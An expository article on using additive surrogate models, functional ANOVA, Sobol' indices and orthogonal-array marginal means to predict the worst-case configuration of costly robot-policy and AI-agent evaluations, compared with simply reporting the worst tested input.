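# Additive surrogate models for finding the worst-case input of an expensive AI evaluation

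## Worst-case inputs and the worst input tested

An additive surrogate model is a statistical model that needs little computation and predicts the result of an expensive test by adding up a separate contribution from each feature of the test's input. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can use it to estimate which input would make a system behave worst when they can run only a small share of the possible inputs. The usual, simpler practice is to run as many inputs as the budget allows and report the worst result seen. The surrogate approach comes from industrial experiments and engineering simulation, where one run can take days and the possible designs far outnumber the runs anyone can pay for.

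### The evaluation as a function

An evaluator wants to know under which conditions a robot arm fails to pick up a block. A policy, a learned program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controls the arm. The conditions the evaluator can vary are the factors: camera position, lighting, table height, block position, and the wording of the instruction. Each setting of a factor is a level, and a configuration is a choice of one level for every factor. With d factors, a configuration is a list x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d), and the evaluation is a function f that assigns each x a badness score f(x), where higher means worse behaviour. The worst case is the configuration with the highest score.

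*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui et al., 2026) sets up its tests this way. It varies an object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height (three levels) and the camera viewpoint (three levels), which gives 1,089 combinations. The arm's limited reach and, in one task, the need to keep objects from overlapping reduce these to between 723 and 804 valid configurations per task. Higher scores are better, from 0 for complete failure up to 2, 3 or 6 for success, but reversing the sign turns them into badness scores and changes nothing else.

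Treating f as deterministic, so that the same configuration always gets the same score, makes the problem much simpler. Many engineering simulators are deterministic. Liao and colleagues made this assumption for their robot after seeing the policy act consistently when they repeated a configuration. Agents, meaning language models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, are less consistent, and the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For agents, f(x) can stand for the average score over many repeats at x, but each value of f then requires running all of those repeats.

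The number of configurations is the product of the number of levels in each factor. Ten yes/no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Five factors with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125, and a sixth five-level factor raises the total to 15,625. The total number of levels grows much more slowly, and the 3,125 configurations are built from only 25 levels.

The cost of running them all depends on the benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and on the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for running an agent through a benchmark once, which range from $64 to $2,270 across five benchmarks and three recent models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, cost $715 with the model Claude 5. Suppose the factors are features of the agent's working conditions, such as the phrasing of its instructions or the choice of tools, and the badness score is its failure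 rate on those 500 tasks. Running 25 configurations would then cost about $18,000, and running all 3,125 would cost about $2.2 million.

Other agent evaluations cost both less and more than that. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks combined. PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Scoring a configuration costs less if one attempt at one task is enough, though one attempt is a poor measure of an agent whose results vary between attempts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or under $2 each. At that rate, many laboratories could afford a sweep of 3,125 configurations.

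Time is the scarce resource in robot evaluations. The robot benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026) took 202 minutes to run 180 physical trials, a little over a minute each, with a standardised procedure for resetting the scene. At that pace, ten trials at each of 3,125 configurations would take about 580 hours. Liao and colleagues ran all 2,331 valid configurations of their three tasks, at roughly a minute each, to have a complete record against which to judge faster methods. They report, though, that researchers in their field usually run fewer than 15 evaluations per task. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers typically run 20 to 30 real trials when comparing policies.

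### What the worst tested input guarantees

The worst tested input is the one with the highest badness score among the n configurations the evaluator has run. Kim, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient optimization of expensive black-box simulators via marginal means*, use the older name "pick-the-winner" for this selection rule. They minimise a function, so their winner is the tested input with the lowest value.

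If the evaluator picked the n configurations at random, the rule carries a guarantee that holds for any f whatever. Call the worst share of all configurations q, for instance the worst 5%. One random run misses that share with probability 1 − q. All n runs miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them lands in it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

To have a chance c of testing at least one configuration from the worst fraction q, the evaluator needs at least ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q) random runs. For q = 5% and c = 95%, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. This number does not depend on how many configurations there are, so 59 random runs work as well for a million configurations as for 3,125 if the aim is only to hit the worst 5%.

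The table applies the formula to several budgets. The last column gives the chance that the single worst of the 3,125 configurations was among those run, which is n / 3,125 if no configuration is repeated.

| Random runs | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | The single worst of 3,125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 54% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 93% | 72% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% | 1.9% |
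| 299 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 9.6% |

Testing 25 of the 3,125 configurations at random will probably turn up at least one of the worst 5% (156 configurations), but will almost certainly miss the very worst. If no two scores are equal, on average about 119 untested configurations are worse than the worst one tested. For a 95% chance of including the very worst, the evaluator would have to test 2,969 configurations.

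The formula also applies to the rank of the worst result found, not its size. If 3,124 configurations score between 2 and 4 and one scores 10, the worst result from 59 random runs will most likely be just under 4, which still satisfies the guarantee.

Engineers in other fields have relied on this arithmetic for decades. Chen and Zhou (1999), in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, used it for control systems with uncertain parameters, where computing the exact worst case is often intractable. It is used most heavily in licensing nuclear reactors. A safety analyst simulates an accident many times with randomly drawn inputs and has to show, with 95% confidence, that 95% of the possible outcomes stay below a limit. To do this, the analyst compares the highest result of 59 runs with the limit. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus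 Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the method to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. It became the dominant method in reactor analysis after the German company GRS adopted it at the end of the 1980s, largely displacing the earlier practice of fitting surrogates to the simulation.

That history doesn't necessarily count against surrogates, because the licensing rule concerns the 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of outcomes exceed, rather than the worst case. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that the highest of 59 runs tends to overpredict the 95th percentile substantially, which is a safe error for licensing. But the highest run tends to underestimate the maximum, which is an unsafe error when the goal is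 to find the worst case.

The highest value found also varies widely from one random sample to the next. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, drew 58 values from a known distribution, noted the highest (about 45), and repeated the process 1,000 times. The highest value in each repeat ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, and it exceeded the original 45 in 224 of them. If two evaluators each test 59 randomly drawn inputs, then before either has seen any results, there is by symmetry an even chance that the second will find a worse input than the first.

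The formula's guarantee assumes random sampling, and its percentages refer to the distribution the evaluator sampled from. If that distribution favours ordinary lighting and a central camera, "the worst 5%" means the worst 5% of a set with few odd camera angles. The guarantee does not apply to a hand-built test suite. Such a suite may do better than random testing if its designer has a good sense of what will break the system, but the formula does not show this.

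Two things speak for the worst tested input all the same. It really happened: there is a recording or a log of the failure, and anyone with the same equipment can try to reproduce it. And it requires no theory of how lighting or camera position affects the robot. Kim and colleagues accept the first of these as a real advantage where a decision has to follow promptly on the tests. The defect is that, for a deterministic f, the error can go in only one direction. The highest score among some of the configurations cannot exceed the highest score among all of them, so the worst tested input either matches the worst case or understates it. (When scores are noisy, the highest one may also owe something to luck and overstate the badness of its own configuration.)

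### Surrogates and the three questions

The alternative is to use the n results as evidence about the configurations that nobody ran. A surrogate is a model fitted to the runs made so far that predicts f for any configuration with negligible computation. *Comparison of surrogate-based uncertainty quantification methods for computationally expensive simulators* (Owen, Challenor and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method, which is to run the simulator on a modest set of inputs, fit a model to the pairs of inputs and outputs, and then use the model in place of the simulator. To look for a worst case, the evaluator computes the prediction for all 3,125 configurations and picks the highest, whether or not it is among the 25 that were run. An additive surrogate predicts by summing one term per factor.

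Every surrogate relies on an assumption about how configurations resemble one another, because 25 scores alone are not enough to predict the other 3,100. If the assumption is wrong, the surrogate may point to a harmless configuration while a worse one is among the runs already made. Kim and colleagues compared general-purpose surrogates with pick-the-winner on standard test functions, using ten runs per input variable. The surrogates came closer to the true optimum on a ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, but did worse on a more irregular function with six inputs. Whether a surrogate beats the worst tested input therefore depends on the particular f, and an evaluator seldom knows in advance whether it will.

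A request for "the worst case" runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Which configuration is worst?
- How bad is it?
- Can the evaluator rule out anything worse?

Chen and Zhou distinguish the first two, asking separately for the maximum of a function and for the input that attains it. One answer can be right while the other is wrong. A surrogate may correctly rank a configuration as the worst but predict a badness of 6 when its true score is 9. It may also predict a maximum close to the true one but assign it to the wrong configuration. Identifying the bad configuration may matter more than an exact score to someone repairing the system, since a single further run, called a confirmation run, will supply the score. The score matters more to someone deciding whether the system is fit for release.

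Ruling out anything worse is the hardest of the three because it is a claim about every untested configuration. As long as f is a black box, an untested configuration could have any score, so only a complete sweep or an assumption about f can exclude a worse one. The worst tested input supports the weaker claim that, with a certain confidence, no more than a share q of the configurations is worse. According to a Stanford AI Lab article on validating autonomous systems, methods that use knowledge of a system's internal design can give high confidence but do not scale to the large neural networks now in use, while black-box testing scales because it gives up formal guarantees.

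*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The maximum of f does not depend on how likely each input is. A configuration that combines the dimmest lighting with the strangest camera angle counts as much as any other, even if no customer will ever encounter it, so the choice of which levels to include partly determines what "worst" means.

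### One-shot and sequential testing

In one-shot testing, the evaluator chooses all n configurations before seeing any results. In sequential testing, the evaluator uses the results so far to choose the next configuration or batch of configurations.

One-shot testing suits evaluations that can run in parallel. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading their agent runs over hundreds of virtual machines. They would have lost most of that gain if each run had had to wait for the previous one. Kim and colleagues chose the one-shot setting because simulating one design of their particle detector can take hundreds of processor-hours, which leaves no time for several rounds when a decision is due. But a laboratory with one robot arm has to run its trials one after another anyway, so adapting the plan adds only some computation between trials.

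Where sequential testing is practical, it can substantially reduce the number of trials needed. Liao and colleagues began with 30 random configurations, fitted a surrogate, ran the configuration expected to be most informative, and repeated this up to a total of 100 trials. This typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials, where accuracy means how well the surrogate predicted performance across all configurations. An evaluator who cares only about the maximum would choose trials differently, so the reduction does not carry over directly to the search for a worst case.

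Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested an airline-booking agent on 70 scenarios by replaying 824 recorded trials under different testing plans. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed look-up to 5 where the task called for an irreversible action. With 50 trials, their adaptive plan found 86% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, against 25% for a plan that went through the scenarios evenly. A simple rule that favoured scenarios with a high weight and a high failure rate so far reached 82%, so most of the gain did not depend on their more elaborate statistics. The even plan caught up as the budget grew, reaching 81% after 700 trials. Their target, the total of weighted failures, was again different from the maximum of f. A plan that returns to the same failing scenario many times scores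 well on total failures but reveals little about scenarios it has not tried.

The coverage formula does not apply to adaptively chosen runs, because it requires the evaluator to pick runs at random, without regard to earlier scores. Liao and colleagues began with 30 random trials, which give about a 79% chance of hitting the worst 5% of configurations. The 70 adaptive trials that followed can only raise that chance, by an amount that depends on f and on how well the surrogate fits it.

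## Splitting performance into main effects and interactions

An additive surrogate assumes that changing one factor has the same effect whatever the settings of the others. Real evaluations rarely meet this assumption exactly, so an evaluator needs to know how far f departs from it. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures this departure. It expresses any function as the exact sum of a constant, a main effect for each factor and a set of interactions.

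### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator tests a robot arm under two levels of lighting and two camera positions, and finds these failure rates:

| | Usual camera | Shifted camera | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Dim light | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Average | 15% | 45% | 30% |

The row and column averages are the marginal means. Subtracting the overall average of 30 from each gives the main effects: −20 points for bright light and +20 for dim, −15 for the usual camera and +15 for the shifted one. The additive part of the function is 30 plus the two main effects that apply, and the interaction is the remainder.

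| Configuration | Failure rate | Additive part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, usual | 5 | −5 | +10 |
| Bright, shifted | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Dim, usual | 25 | 35 | −10 |
| Dim, shifted | 75 | 65 | +10 |

The interaction arises because shifting the camera adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate in bright light but 50 in dim light. The main effect is the average of the two, 30 points. The additive part predicts a 65% failure rate for the worst configuration, whose true rate is 75%, though it still identifies that configuration as the worst. It also predicts an impossible negative failure rate for the mildest configuration. Fitting the sum on a transformed scale can prevent negative predictions.

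### The general decomposition

With d factors, the decomposition is

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, x₂, …, x_d).

It has one term for every subset of the factors, or 2ᵈ terms in all. Each term comes from averaging f over the factors that the term leaves out and then subtracting the smaller terms:

- f₀ is the average of f over all configurations.
- fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average of f with factor i held at xᵢ, minus f₀.
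- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the average of f with factors i and j both held fixed, minus fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ) and f₀.

Terms for larger groups of factors follow the same rule. The last term, which involves all d factors, is whatever remains after subtracting the others, so the sum is exact.

In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out that an analyst can move amounts between the interactions and the main effects without changing any prediction, so two models that seem to contradict each other may be the same function. The averaging rule removes this freedom because every term it produces, except the constant, averages to zero over each of its own factors.

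Their example uses the logical operations AND and OR. An AND robot fails only if the light is dim and the camera has moved, while an OR robot fails if either condition holds. When the four configurations are weighted equally, both robots have main effects of ±25 points for each factor and an interaction of ±25 points. Only the sign of the interaction differs, even though AND and OR look like different kinds of interaction. A robot that fails when exactly one of the two conditions holds has no main effects.

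The zero averages also make the terms orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different terms averages to zero. For example, at a fixed light level, the main effect of lighting is constant and the interaction between lighting and camera averages to zero over the camera positions, so their product also averages to zero. The same argument works for any two different terms, because at least one factor appears in only one of them, and averaging over that factor first gives zero. This requires the factors to vary independently. Otherwise the camera positions would have different weights at different light levels, and the interaction would no longer average to zero at every light level.

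This decomposition came out of several lines of research. Owen (2016), in the lecture *Sobol' Indices*, starts from a 1923 study by Fisher and MacKenzie of how potato varieties respond to fertiliser, which applied ANOVA to tables of crop yields. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, extended the idea from tables to functions of independent random variables. Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, used a similar decomposition to show that the jackknife, a common way of estimating a statistic's variance, tends to overestimate it. Ilya Sobol' found the same decomposition in 1969 while working on numerical integration. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, added a random-sampling method for estimating how sensitive a function is to any group of its inputs.

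### Sobol' indices and low-order functions

Because the terms are orthogonal, their variances add up to the variance of f. In the two-by-two example the variance of the four failure rates is 725, made up of 400 from lighting (20²), 225 from the camera (15²) and 100 from the interaction (10²). Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, defines the index of each term as its share of the total:

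S_u = Var(f_u) / Var(f),

where u is the group of factors in the term. These Sobol' indices sum to 1. Here they are 55% for lighting, 31% for the camera and 14% for the interaction, so the additive part holds 625/725, or 86%, of the variance.

A factor's total index is its own index plus the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. Lighting has a total index of 69% and the camera has one of 45%. A large gap between a factor's own index and its total index indicates strong interactions, according to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021).

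Sobol' proved that if an analyst drops every term above some order, the mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance of f, equals the sum of the dropped terms' indices. The function is exactly additive when the main-effect indices sum to 1. In the example, keeping only the main effects gives an error of 14% of the variance. This error is an average over all configurations, so main effects with a high share of the variance may still not identify the worst case. In a made-up table of potato yields in Owen's lecture, the main effects account for about 80% of the variance, but their sum is highest for a combination that yields 145.0 kg, while another yields 160.9 kg.

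A function is dominated by low-order terms if the main effects and the interactions among a few factors account for nearly all its variance. Owen describes a common measure of this, the effective dimension, which is the smallest s for which the terms with at most s factors account for more than 99% of the variance. The two-by-two example has effective dimension 2. The mean dimension is the average number of factors per term, weighted by each term's share of the variance. It is 1 for an additive function and 1.14 for the example. Owen reports a function of 500 inputs whose mean dimension is about 1.005, which makes it additive for most practical purposes.

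Even a function built entirely by multiplication can be largely additive in this sense. Sobol' multiplied eight functions of one input each, two of which varied a lot and six only a little. The eight main effects accounted for 78% of the variance of the product.

Engineers and statisticians often expect low-order terms to dominate. This rule of thumb, called the sparsity-of-effects principle, has mixed support. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks, tree-based models and two kinds of additive model on six standard datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, then decomposed the models' predictions. Main effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for more than 80% of the variance on every dataset.

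Main effects alone can explain much less of the variance. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) reports that main effects accounted for almost all of the variance in the output of a model that classifies mushrooms, but 45% for a model of the board game Connect-4, 36% for one of the video game Dota 2, and 0.3% for one that classifies poker hands. The poker result makes sense, because a pair depends on two cards matching and no single card reveals much. These models were all trained on tabular data, some with correlated inputs, so the percentages do not carry over to robot or agent evaluations. But the range shows that the additive share depends on the function, so a high share cannot be assumed.

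### How many numbers each model needs

Additive models are attractive when runs are few because they have few unknowns. A factor with five levels has five effects, but these average to zero, so any four determine the fifth. The interaction of two such factors has 4 × 4 = 16 free parameters, and that of three has 4³ = 64. With 20 factors, the main effects have 20 × 4 = 80 free parameters in total, while the interactions of the 190 pairs have 190 × 16 = 3,040.

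| Terms | 5 factors with 5 levels | 20 factors with 5 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Main effects | 20 | 80 |
| Pairs | 160 | 3,040 |
| Triples | 640 | 72,960 |
| All orders together | 3,125 | about 95 trillion |

The last row equals the number of configurations, a general identity that Ferrere and colleagues derive in their paper on categorical inputs. An evaluator who wanted every term in the decomposition would therefore have to run every configuration. Running fewer requires assuming that most terms are zero or small.

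Without further assumptions, fitting a model takes at least as many runs as it has unknowns. The software-repair benchmark in the previous section costs $715 per configuration, so the 81 runs needed to fit a constant and 20 main effects would cost about $58,000. Adding all pairwise interactions would raise the minimum to 3,121 runs and about $2.2 million. An evaluator would also want extra runs to average out noise and to see how well the model fits.

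The same growth limits models of continuous inputs. A function of 20 inputs splits into more than a million terms. Darges and Weidensager argue in *A Weighted Kernel Method for Approximation That Adapts to Learned Multivariable Structure* (2026) that approximation in many dimensions is tractable only if a method can concentrate on the few terms that matter. Choi, Park and colleagues note in *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) that existing methods for learning such models usually stop at main effects or pairs because higher-order interactions take too much computation. Evaluators are usually limited by the number of runs, and they reach that limit much sooner than the limit on computation.

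### The weights behind the averages

The calculations so far gave every configuration equal weight. Changing the distribution over the inputs changes the decomposition of the same function. Suppose that dim light and a shifted camera each occur one time in ten, independently of each other. The average failure rate falls from 30% to 8.4%, and the main effects become +21.6 points for dim light and +12.6 points for the shifted camera. The additive part now predicts a failure rate of 42.6% for the worst configuration instead of 65%, although the robot still fails there 75% of the time. The error for that configuration grows from 10 to 32.4 points, but its weight falls from 25% to 1%, and the additive share of the variance only falls from 86% to 84%.

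Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects are meaningful only relative to a distribution. When they decomposed a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the distribution they assumed. Weighting all configurations equally is often the wrong choice for describing observational data. In *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that build in equal weights. Equal weights are easier to defend in a search for the worst case, because the maximum of f does not depend on how often each configuration occurs.

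Correlated factors cause a different problem. Suppose dim light and a shifted camera tend to occur together, so that 40% of the runs have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The average failure rate is now 36%. Runs in dim light fail 65% of the time and runs with a shifted camera 63%, which is 29 and 27 points above average. Adding both differences to the average predicts a 92% failure rate for the worst configuration, but the true rate is 75%. The sum is too high because most runs in dim light also have a shifted camera, so each factor's average already includes part of the other's effect.

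*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) and related work replace full orthogonality with a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality. Each interaction must still be orthogonal to every function of only some of its factors, but the main effects may be correlated with one another. In the example, this restores main effects of ±20 and ±15, now around an average of 36, and puts the worst configuration at 71%. But the variance no longer divides fully among the individual effects. Of a total of 1,049, lighting contributes 400, the camera 225 and the interaction 64. The other 360 comes from the two main effects rising and falling together, so it can't be assigned to either factor alone. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that ordinary Sobol' indices can mislead in such cases.

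If two factors always change together, no analysis can separate their effects. In an example from Ferrere and colleagues, two yes/no inputs are always equal, so a model that uses only the first makes the same predictions as a model that uses only the second. They also consider two yes/no inputs that take only three of their four combinations. A constant and two main effects then fit the three values perfectly, whatever they are, so an interaction can't be detected. If an evaluator had run only the three milder configurations of the robot arm, the additive model would fit them exactly but predict 15 + 25 − 5 = 35% for the fourth, less than half the true rate.

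Evaluators who choose their own test conditions can avoid most of this by combining the levels of different factors evenly. They can't control the combinations in logs from ordinary use, and physical limits can leave gaps even in a planned test, as the arm's limited reach did for Liao and colleagues.

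## Predicting an untested worst case from factor averages

An evaluator who combines the levels of different factors evenly can fit an additive surrogate using only averages. Statisticians call this method the analysis of marginal means. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, popularised it in the 1980s as a way to find the best settings for a product or manufacturing process. To find the worst case, an evaluator chooses the level of each factor with the highest average badness score.

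### Averaging the scores at each level

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a balanced set of configurations, in which each level of a factor appears equally often with each level of every other factor.
2. Run them all, and average the scores at each level of each factor. These averages estimate the marginal means.
3. For each factor, find the level with the highest average.
4. Combine those levels into a single configuration, which is the predicted worst case.

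Suppose a robot arm's failure rate, in percent, is

f = 10 + 20x₁ + 30x₂ + 5x₃,

where x₁ = 1 means dim light, x₂ = 1 a shifted camera and x₃ = 1 a reworded instruction, and 0 stands for normal conditions. The evaluator doesn't know this formula and can afford four of the eight configurations. The runs at 000, 011, 101 and 110 give failure rates of 10, 45, 35 and 60.

| Factor | Average at level 0 | Average at level 1 | Difference |
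|---|---|---|---|
| Light (x₁) | (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5 | (35 + 60) / 2 = 47.5 | 20 |
| Camera (x₂) | (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 | (45 + 60) / 2 = 52.5 | 30 |
| Instruction (x₃) | (10 + 60) / 2 = 35 | (45 + 35) / 2 = 40 | 5 |

The differences match the 20, 30 and 5 in the formula. All three factors have their higher average at level 1, so the predicted worst case is 111, which the evaluator has not run. Its predicted score is the overall average of 37.5 plus the amount by which each factor's level-1 average exceeds it, which gives 37.5 + 10 + 15 + 2.5 = 65. This equals the true failure rate at 111, and is higher than the 60% at 110, the worst tested input.

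If the evaluator had run the other four configurations (001, 010, 100 and 111), the level averages would have been exactly the same, but the worst tested input would have been the worst case. Picking the worst tested input finds the worst case only if the evaluator runs the half that contains it, while the averages identify it from either half if the effects are additive and the scores are not too noisy.

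### Orthogonal arrays

The four configurations in the example form an orthogonal array, a table with one row per run and one column per factor. C. R. Rao introduced these arrays in the 1940s, and Taguchi started basing his methods on them while visiting the Indian Statistical Institute in the early 1950s. An array has strength 2 if every pair of levels appears equally often in any two columns. In the example, light and camera take the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, and so do the other two pairs of factors.

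This balance makes the other factors cancel out. Of the two runs in dim light, one has the usual camera position and one the shifted position, and the same holds for the two runs in bright light. If the effects add up, the camera contributes the same 15 points to both averages, so it drops out of the difference between them. The argument works for any number of factors. When f is additive, the average at level a of factor i is

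f₀ + fᵢ(a) + (the average of every other main effect over all its levels),

and the last part is zero because main effects average to zero. Without noise, the average over the array is therefore exactly the marginal mean over all configurations.

Changing one factor at a time breaks the balance. Suppose runs at 000, 100, 010 and 001 gave failure rates of 10, 30, 40 and 15. The average would be 15 with the reworded instruction and 26.7 with the original. Rewording appears to help only because the one run that used it had normal light and a normal camera. Subtracting the failure rate at 000 from each of the others would give the right effects, as would fitting the additive surrogate by least squares. An orthogonal array doesn't need this correction, because its plain averages already give the least-squares fit.

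Orthogonal arrays also make better use of noisy scores. The one-at-a-time plan estimates each effect as the difference between just two of its four runs. The array uses all four runs for each of the three effects, taking the difference between two averages of two runs. This halves the variance of each estimate, and the one-at-a-time plan would need eight runs to match it. In *Analysis-of-marginal-Tail-Means (ATM)*, Mak and Wu (2018) attribute the method's efficiency to this reuse of each run for every factor.

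The saving grows with the number of factors and levels. For five factors with five levels each, an orthogonal array needs 25 runs, and each level appears in five of them. A one-at-a-time plan has 21 configurations, a baseline and 20 single changes, and running each five times would take 105 runs. At the software-repair benchmark's $715 per configuration, the 80 extra runs would cost about $57,000.

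However, so few runs cannot separate all the effects. In the example, x₃ is 1 in exactly the two runs where x₁ and x₂ differ, so if light and camera interacted, the averages would show the interaction as an effect of the instruction. Arrays of higher strength reduce this mixing but need more runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes such an array for small language models with five training ingredients, each on or off. Its core experiment covered 16 of the 32 combinations, those with an odd number of ingredients switched on, and trained two models on each. Sixteen results are just enough to separate the constant, the five main effects and the ten pairwise interactions. But each main effect is mixed with the interaction of the other four ingredients, and each pairwise interaction with that of the other three. The estimates are accurate only if these higher-order interactions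 are small.

### The case for picking the winner

Statisticians criticised Taguchi's way of analysing the results. Ma, Mao and Wu (1990), in *An Investigation of OA-based Methods for Parameter Design Optimization*, argued that simpler alternatives exist. They showed that marginal means can give poor results when effects aren't additive, and instead recommended a method they named "pick-the-winner".

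Mak and Wu illustrate the problem with a small grid of two five-level factors, where the aim is to find the lowest value. Each level's average comes from two runs. Both factors have their lowest average at level 3, so the predicted minimum combines those two levels. That combination scores 6, which is worse than the 4 from a run already made.

This failure is serious for a manufacturer who puts the predicted settings straight into production, but an evaluator can limit the damage with a confirmation run. If the predicted worst case is milder than the worst tested input, the evaluator reports the worst tested input and has used one extra run. The evaluator still doesn't know where the true worst case is, but wouldn't have learned that from pick-the-winner either.

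### The Friedman and DetPep10 functions

Jeff Wu, who had co-written the 1990 critique, later compared the two methods with Simon Mak on functions whose true optimum is known. Mak and Wu gave every input five levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and averaged the results over 100 random orthogonal arrays. They minimised, so lower values are better. The Friedman function has five inputs and 3,125 configurations:

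f(x) = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

The DetPep10 function, in the version they used, has three inputs and 125 configurations:

f(x) = 4(x₁ − 2 + 8x₂ − 8x₂²)² + (3 − 4x₂)² + 16√(x₃ + 1)(2x₃ − 1)² + 30 ln(1 + x₃).

| Function | Runs | Marginal means | Pick-the-winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 25 | 2.13 | 5.33 |
| | 50 | 1.95 | 4.21 |
| | 75 | 1.87 | 4.14 |
| | all 3,125 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
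| DetPep10 | 25 | 11.45 | 11.22 |
| | 50 | 11.42 | 10.98 |
| | all 125 | 11.41 | 10.83 |

On the Friedman function, which has a true optimum of 1.81, marginal means get within 0.32 of the optimum after 25 runs, while pick-the-winner misses it by 3.52. Even with three times as many runs, pick-the-winner ends up farther from the optimum than marginal means do with 25.

Pick-the-winner does better than marginal means on DetPep10 at every sample size. Marginal means miss the optimum of 10.83 by 0.62 with 25 runs, and still miss it by 0.58 when every configuration has been observed. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from assuming that effects add up, and more data cannot remove it.

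The Friedman function is the harder test, because 25 runs cover only 0.8% of its configurations. The same number covers 20% of DetPep10's, which gives pick-the-winner a one-in-five chance of testing the optimum itself. DetPep10 ranges from 10.8 to 45.7 over its 125 configurations, and with 25 runs both methods have errors of at most 2% of that range. On the Friedman function, pick-the-winner's error is 14% of the range.

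Marginal means fail on DetPep10 because the interaction between x₁ and x₂ changes which level of x₁ is best. The best level is 0.7 on average, but 0.3 when x₂ is at its own best level. Mak and Wu attribute the failure to many interactions, but the three-input formula contains only this one, and it accounts for about 2% of the variance over the 125 configurations. The Friedman function also has a single interaction, which accounts for about 7%, so DetPep10 is the more additive of the two by Sobol' indices.

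Evaluators look for the maximum, however, and marginal means find it exactly for both functions when every configuration is observed (26.7 for Friedman and 45.7 for DetPep10). The method can therefore miss one extreme of a function and find the other.

### Results with more factors

Mak and Wu also tested functions with 8 to 24 inputs of four levels each. The table gives the median result over 100 trials after a single orthogonal array, and lower values are again better. The exponential function is nearly additive, the camel function has moderate interactions, and the Shubert function has strong ones.

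| Function | Factors | Runs | Marginal means | Pick-the-winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 9 | 32 | 0.01 | 3.85 |
| | 18 | 64 | 0.02 | 15.5 |
| Camel | 8 | 32 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| | 24 | 128 | −0.58 | 2.63 |
| Shubert | 10 | 48 | −0.000003 | −0.00016 |
| | 24 | 128 | −6.4 × 10⁻¹² | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The exponential function cannot fall below zero, so marginal means came very close to its optimum after testing 32 of the 262,144 configurations. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raised the median result only from 0.01 to 0.13, because averaging over several runs cancels much of the noise.

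General-purpose surrogates did worse than pick-the-winner on the irregular camel function in the tests by Kim and colleagues. On this function, marginal means does about as well as pick-the-winner with eight factors and much better with 24, despite the interactions. With more factors, the best tested input falls further short of the optimum, while each level average still uses many runs. Mak and Wu conclude that when there are many factors and few runs, a well-estimated additive model can work better than a poorly estimated model with interactions. On the Shubert function, which is essentially a product of one term per input, pick-the-winner does better with both 10 and 24 factors.

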